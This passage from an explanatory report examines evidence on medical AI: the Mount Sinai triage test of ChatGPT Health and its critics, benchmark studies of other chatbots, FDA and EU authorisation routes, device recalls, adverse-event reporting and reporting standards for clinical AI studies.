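OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood results, and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each of these 60 cases, which produced 960 answers. In each answer, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

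When the emergency department was the only correct choice, the chatbot chose something less urgent in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. This became the headline figure, but all 64 answers concerned two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. After the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones.

| Emergency | Missed with measurements | Missed with symptoms only |
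|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six conditions, the chatbot missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. The researchers chose the mix of conditions, so neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in real users. The errors also depended heavily on the case, as with model B. As one reviewer told Ramaswamy and colleagues, 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the output.

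The asthma cases are still worrying. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the blood results suggested that breathing might soon fail. In its explanations, the chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It seems to have recognised established emergencies but not one that was still developing, a mistake that an average over many cases could easily hide.

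OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI For Health* reports that a spokesperson welcomed research on the tool and said it was meant for follow-up medical questions, that few people had access so far and that the company was improving it.

The reply about intended use is only partly convincing. A reviewer noted that OpenAI's launch material described advice on "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to what the test measured. Emergency referral is also a main theme of HealthBench, the company's set of medical tests. A person with chest pain may ask the chatbot about it whatever the company intends.

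### Removing or adding information

The study presented each case with and without measurements, so it also tested how well the chatbot coped with missing information. For patients who could safely stay at home, the chatbot gave the right advice 65.6% of the time when it had the measurements and 4.7% when it had only the symptoms. In nearly all the remaining cases it told people to see a doctor, which is a cautious response when there is no examination or blood result to rule out something worse.

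Whether the lower figure is a failure depends on the right answer to the shortened case. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same answer after removing the measurements, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues object to. For example, a person who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, so a ketoacidosis case without one is rather artificial.

The researchers also inserted an irrelevant remark intended to bias the chatbot's judgement. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, 13.3% of answers shifted with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule one out.

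ChatGPT Health can also display a notice directing people to crisis support. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind, the notice appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also included laboratory results and vital signs. Six other suicide scenarios showed no consistent pattern. The notice never appeared in two of them, even though the patient also had a method in mind.

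### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that the test measured what ChatGPT Health would do for an ordinary user. The prompts asked for a single letter and told the chatbot to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers ran the 60 cases through six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. (They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia.)

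| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The share of emergencies rated too low tripled between the first and third rows, although the medical facts were the same. These percentages come from only four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis.

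Two other LLMs graded the free-text answers by converting them into letters on a four-level urgency scale. Whenever they rated an emergency too low, the answer had advised seeing someone the same day. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also included conditions, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose test was high. A doctor who reviewed 23 answers considered 20 safe, and often disagreed with the benchmark about the right level of urgency.

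Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a number that changes this much with the answer format cannot be a stable property of the models. Their case against the 52% figure is strong, but it does not show that the models are safe. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice itself. Advice that depends on a glucose test also does not help someone who cannot do the test or does not understand the condition. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to use correct suggestions.

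In their earlier asthma experiment, three models that were usually or always wrong when they had to answer with a letter recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. The one-letter format made those models look worse, but it made models look better on the Mount Sinai cases, so it does not consistently lower or raise scores. Adding instructions to think like a frontline clinician produced the best results, 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 88.3% for GPT-5.4, though each figure comes from a single run.

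### Other chatbots

Results for other products and cases vary widely. On the Mount Sinai cases, OpenEvidence, a medical assistant mainly for doctors, missed 12.5% of emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that it missed a quarter of the emergencies with only symptoms but none of those with measurements. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

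Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 models on 112 invented psychiatric cases. The models underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. Overall accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, and 97% of the errors were towards too much urgency. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate the urgency of other cases more, the same trade-off that a threshold creates in a cancer model.

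The models' stated confidence was no help. It was high in 96% of answers, including all 23 that underrated an emergency. Doctors could not have provided a perfect standard either, because two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The models also had an advantage that they would lack in practice. Each message contained every relevant fact and was typically 564 words long, much more than most distressed people would write. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant.)

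### From written cases to patients

Goh, Bean, Ramaswamy, Weilnhammer and their colleagues all used written cases, so their results cannot show whether patients' health improves when they or their doctors use a language model. The inpatient study compared models with real ward diagnoses, but a higher diagnostic score does not show that patients recover faster.

A health service could test this by offering a chatbot to randomly chosen patients and following everyone through their medical records. The trial would have to be large because emergencies are rare. Suppose 1% of users have an emergency, and the chatbot raises the share of them who reach hospital in time from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 emergencies, and so about 39,000 users, in each group. A study of how doctors use a model could be smaller because it could count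 errors in ordinary consultations, but it would measure doctors' decisions rather than patients' health.

The researchers would also need the company's agreement to keep one version of the chatbot running until the trial ended, or at least a record of which version each person used.

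## Market authorisation in the United States and Europe: which evidence is required

A company usually needs permission from the FDA to sell diagnostic software in the United States, because the agency regulates most such software as a medical device. The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of them uses generative AI, the family of programs that includes language models. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

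FDA authorisation is a reason to trust a product only if the FDA required good evidence, and the evidence it requires depends on the product's route to market.

### Three routes to the American market

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes to the US market. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and go through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate, in its intended use, technology and performance testing. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so the company makes a de novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval.

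The last column of the table comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which examined 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023.

| Route | What the company has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to an earlier device, with no general requirement for a prospective study in patients | 668 (96.7%) |
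| De novo | Safety and effectiveness in its own right | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, supported by clinical evidence | 3 (0.4%) |

IDx-DR, which was tested in a trial of 900 people, took the de novo route. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains that once the FDA has authorised a new kind of device through this route, later products can use it as their predicate.

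Accuracy can fall over a chain of such comparisons. Suppose, hypothetically, that the FDA accepted any product whose sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predecessor's. If the first device had a sensitivity of 90%, the fifth product after it could have a sensitivity of 80%, even though each product had passed its comparison. A new device may also have risks that its predicate did not. Lin and colleagues note that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI, which could not have learned a shortcut from training images.

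### What the public record contains

The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, and several teams have searched them for clinical evidence. According to MedTech Dive, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no clinical validation data for 226 of 521 devices (43%).

Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Ren, Zheng and colleagues reused that sample in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Of the 903 devices, 505 have a reported clinical performance study, 218 do not, and the information is missing for 180. The share without a reported study is therefore 24%, or 44% if the 180 are included.

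A reported study may still give a doctor little information. Lin and colleagues found a figure for sensitivity in only 166 of their 691 summaries (24%), and a description of the patients' demographics in 31 (4.5%). The low share reporting sensitivity is less concerning because some entries are scanners that use AI to process images and do not diagnose anything.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The title claims more than the method can support, because the researchers took their trial registrations from links on the FDA's pages and could have missed a trial that a university ran after the product went on sale.

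Evidence for a device may exist even if it hasn't been made public. The FDA explains on *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts its device list, that its summaries leave out most of the information companies may submit. A company could have tested its software on 5,000 patients and shown the results only to the FDA.

A doctor can't examine unpublished results, so she can't check whether the tested patients resembled her own and has to rely on the FDA's judgement. A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), gives some reason for concern about the quality of the FDA's review. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had become less able to handle the large number of AI devices. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit lost their jobs or left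 in 2025. A government spokesperson said the FDA still applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

### Recalls

Recalls show which authorised products later proved faulty. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against recall records in November 2024 and found that companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Each of the study's often-cited 182 "recall events" pairs one recall number with one device, so a fault that affects several products is counted several times.

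The manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost functions, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. A diagnostic error here is not necessarily a mistake by the AI. The reasons Lin and colleagues list for recalling 40 devices include images that could appear flipped, software that could bring up another patient's scan, a short battery life, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One product accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Verification could have caught many of these faults, as in the Philips recall.

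The first year after clearance seems to be the riskiest. Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within that year, but many of the devices were new and had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Lee and colleagues also calculated a survival curve, which allows for the devices' different ages. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. This pattern suggests that some faults come to light only once hospitals start using a product.

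It is harder to say whether better evidence before sale would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. However, recalls were far more common for products that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

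Ren and colleagues did adjust for it. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The margins of error were so wide that there may be no difference.

### Why a missed diagnosis seldom appears in the reports

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury it may have caused, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these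 two are the worst, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

Several things have to happen before a missed cancer is reported to the FDA's MAUDE database. Another doctor has to find the cancer, perhaps years later and at a different hospital. Somebody then has to go back to the original scan, look up what the software returned and suspect the software rather than the radiologist. Finally, they have to regard the miss as a malfunction.

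That last hurdle may be the hardest. A program with a sensitivity of 87% will miss about 13 of every 100 cases even when it works as described, so no single miss shows that anything is wrong. If its sensitivity falls to 75%, it will miss about 12 more of every 100 cases, but nobody can tell which misses are the additional ones.

A report about one patient also cannot show whether a device's probabilities are well calibrated. Babic and colleagues point out that a device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may still be right about the odds. It is badly calibrated if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill.

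Reports of missed diagnoses can be hard to interpret. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been a false negative. The company investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software. The risk to the patient was the same either way, but a researcher who used the report to judge the algorithm would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Reports also often omit details that might help. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report.

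Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Anyone can read these reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, but they seldom contain enough information to determine whether a device failed as claimed. At least 16 were claims that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

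The investigation includes figures on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years afterwards. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, denies any link between the AI and the alleged injuries. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell whether problems became more frequent or surgeons just used the system more.

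Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes in how hospitals use their devices. This would suit diagnostic software much better than reports of individual cases, because a fall in sensitivity shows up only in totals. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after sale.

### Changes agreed in advance

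Until recently, a company that significantly changed an authorised device generally had to make a new submission. Since 2022, American law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Mondaq, a plan should list specific changes that stay within the intended use and specify which parts of the model may change, the test data, the statistical methods and the pass marks.

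Imagine a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company may retrain the model twice a year on new photographs. The patients, cameras and purpose stay the same.
2. It tests each new version on a fixed set of photographs from 400 people with referable disease and 1,600 without it. The photographs come from clinics that supplied no training data, and the people who train the model never see them.
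3. It releases the new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 85%. Specificity has its own minimum.

| Retrained version | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 364 of 400 | 91% | 88% to 94% | Release |
| B | 348 of 400 | 87% | 84% to 90% | Do not release |

Version B found more than 85% of the cases, but its true sensitivity could easily be below the minimum. The company therefore has to leave the existing version in use, though it may retrain and try again as the plan allows. To release version B anyway, or to lower the minimum to 80%, it would probably need a new submission. StarFish Medical describes a similar example from the FDA's guidance, in which a company may retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin.

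A fixed minimum prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each product only has to match the one before it. However, a company that tests many versions could still have one pass by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tried 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%. The real figure would be lower because every version is tested on the same photographs, but a good plan should still limit the number of attempts.

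As the test set ages, it becomes less representative. After five years it may contain no photographs from the cameras that clinics now use, so new versions could keep passing while performance in clinics got worse. The company could add recent patients each year and report their results separately to preserve the comparison with earlier versions.

### How much evidence survives an update

How much of the evidence for an earlier version still applies to a new one depends on how often their outputs differ, and for which patients. The size of the software change is a poor guide, because moving a threshold alters a single number in the program but can change the result for thousands of people.

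Accuracy studies are fairly easy to update if the company has kept the original images and never used them for training, because it could compare the new version with the old one on those images in an afternoon. In the IDx-DR trial, 198 of the people with a usable result had more than mild retinopathy. If the two versions disagreed about only four of them, their sensitivities on those 198 patients could differ by at most 4/198, or about two percentage points.

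A trial of patient outcomes cannot be repeated for a new version of the software using only stored images. In the MASAI trial, the software's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. A new version could score the stored mammograms, but those scores would not show what a second radiologist would have noticed or which women would then have avoided an interval cancer. If the two versions gave nearly every woman the same score, one could reasonably assume that the trial's results still applied. If they disagreed about one woman in ten, the trial would be much weaker evidence for the new version, even if the new version had higher measured sensitivity.

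A change control plan deals mainly with accuracy, so a company can follow its plan and still not know whether doctors respond to the new version as they did to the old one.

### Decision support and generative AI

Some diagnostic software needs no FDA authorisation. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The law treats this transparency as a substitute for review by the regulator. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an image classifier cannot qualify even if it explains its output clearly.

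The exclusion makes sense if doctors check the advice they are given. The mammography experiments give reason to doubt that they do, because even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong advice about images they could see for themselves. Language models add a further difficulty. A doctor can compare a model's persuasive list of reasons for a diagnosis with the patient's record, but those reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis.

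A June 2026 Congressional Research Service report describes the FDA's updated guidance on decision support and on wellness products as "somewhat deregulatory". The guidance is not binding, and the conditions that Congress set still apply. The FDA had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for. This is one reason OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis matters. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one of the paper's ideas, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, and its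 performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. The assessment would have to rely mainly on the clinical part, because benchmark scores poorly predicted how well members of the public did with a chatbot.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could be a fair exchange if the monitoring counted errors across many patients. Under the present system of individual reports, the FDA would give up evidence before sale and gain little evidence afterwards.

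### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer gathers clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefits for its intended use, and must keep the evaluation up to date after sale. Most diagnostic software also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the evidence. A manufacturer may use data from another device if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. The regulation does not generally require a randomised trial for diagnostic software.

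Laboratory tests fall under separate rules, which have become much stricter. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* reports that under the old rules, manufacturers had certified 24 of 26 AI products for digital pathology themselves. The current rules put most such software in a class that needs outside review, although the market has not yet fully made the transition.

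The AI Act adds duties for AI that qualifies as a medical device and needs a notified body's review, which it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and manufacturers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. The Act also lets manufacturers agree changes in advance, much like the American plans.

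The Act does not define what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for detecting a tumour or sepsis. It also does not yet specify trials of patient outcomes, as the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* points out. Manufacturers and notified bodies will have to decide the required accuracy for each product, as they already do under the device regulation.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, a hospital buying diagnostic software in Europe has to rely mainly on the clinical evaluation.

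European safety notices can also reveal problems that American records miss. Ren and colleagues found problem reports for 77 of the 903 devices they studied in MAUDE or on the websites of 18 European regulators, but only 16 of the 77 appeared in both. Some products may be sold in only one market, but a hospital that checks a product's history should search both sets of records.

### What researchers have to disclose

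Reporting standards list what researchers should include when they publish a study. Journals often ask researchers to follow them, but they are separate from the rules for authorisation. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers prediction models such as those for sepsis. Researchers following it should report where the data came from, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing values and how well the model performed, including its calibration. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials. Researchers have to state which version of the software they tested, what they learned from its errors, how staff selected its inputs and dealt with unusable ones, and how people used its outputs.

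None of these standards sets a minimum level of performance. A paper on the first Epic sepsis model could follow every item and still report a sensitivity of 33%, and a good program may be described in a badly written paper. The standards help readers judge whether a figure applies to their own hospital.

The FDA's public summaries would be far more useful if they included the information specified in these standards. Ren and colleagues would then have known whether a clinical study existed for each of the 180 devices for which they had to record this as missing.
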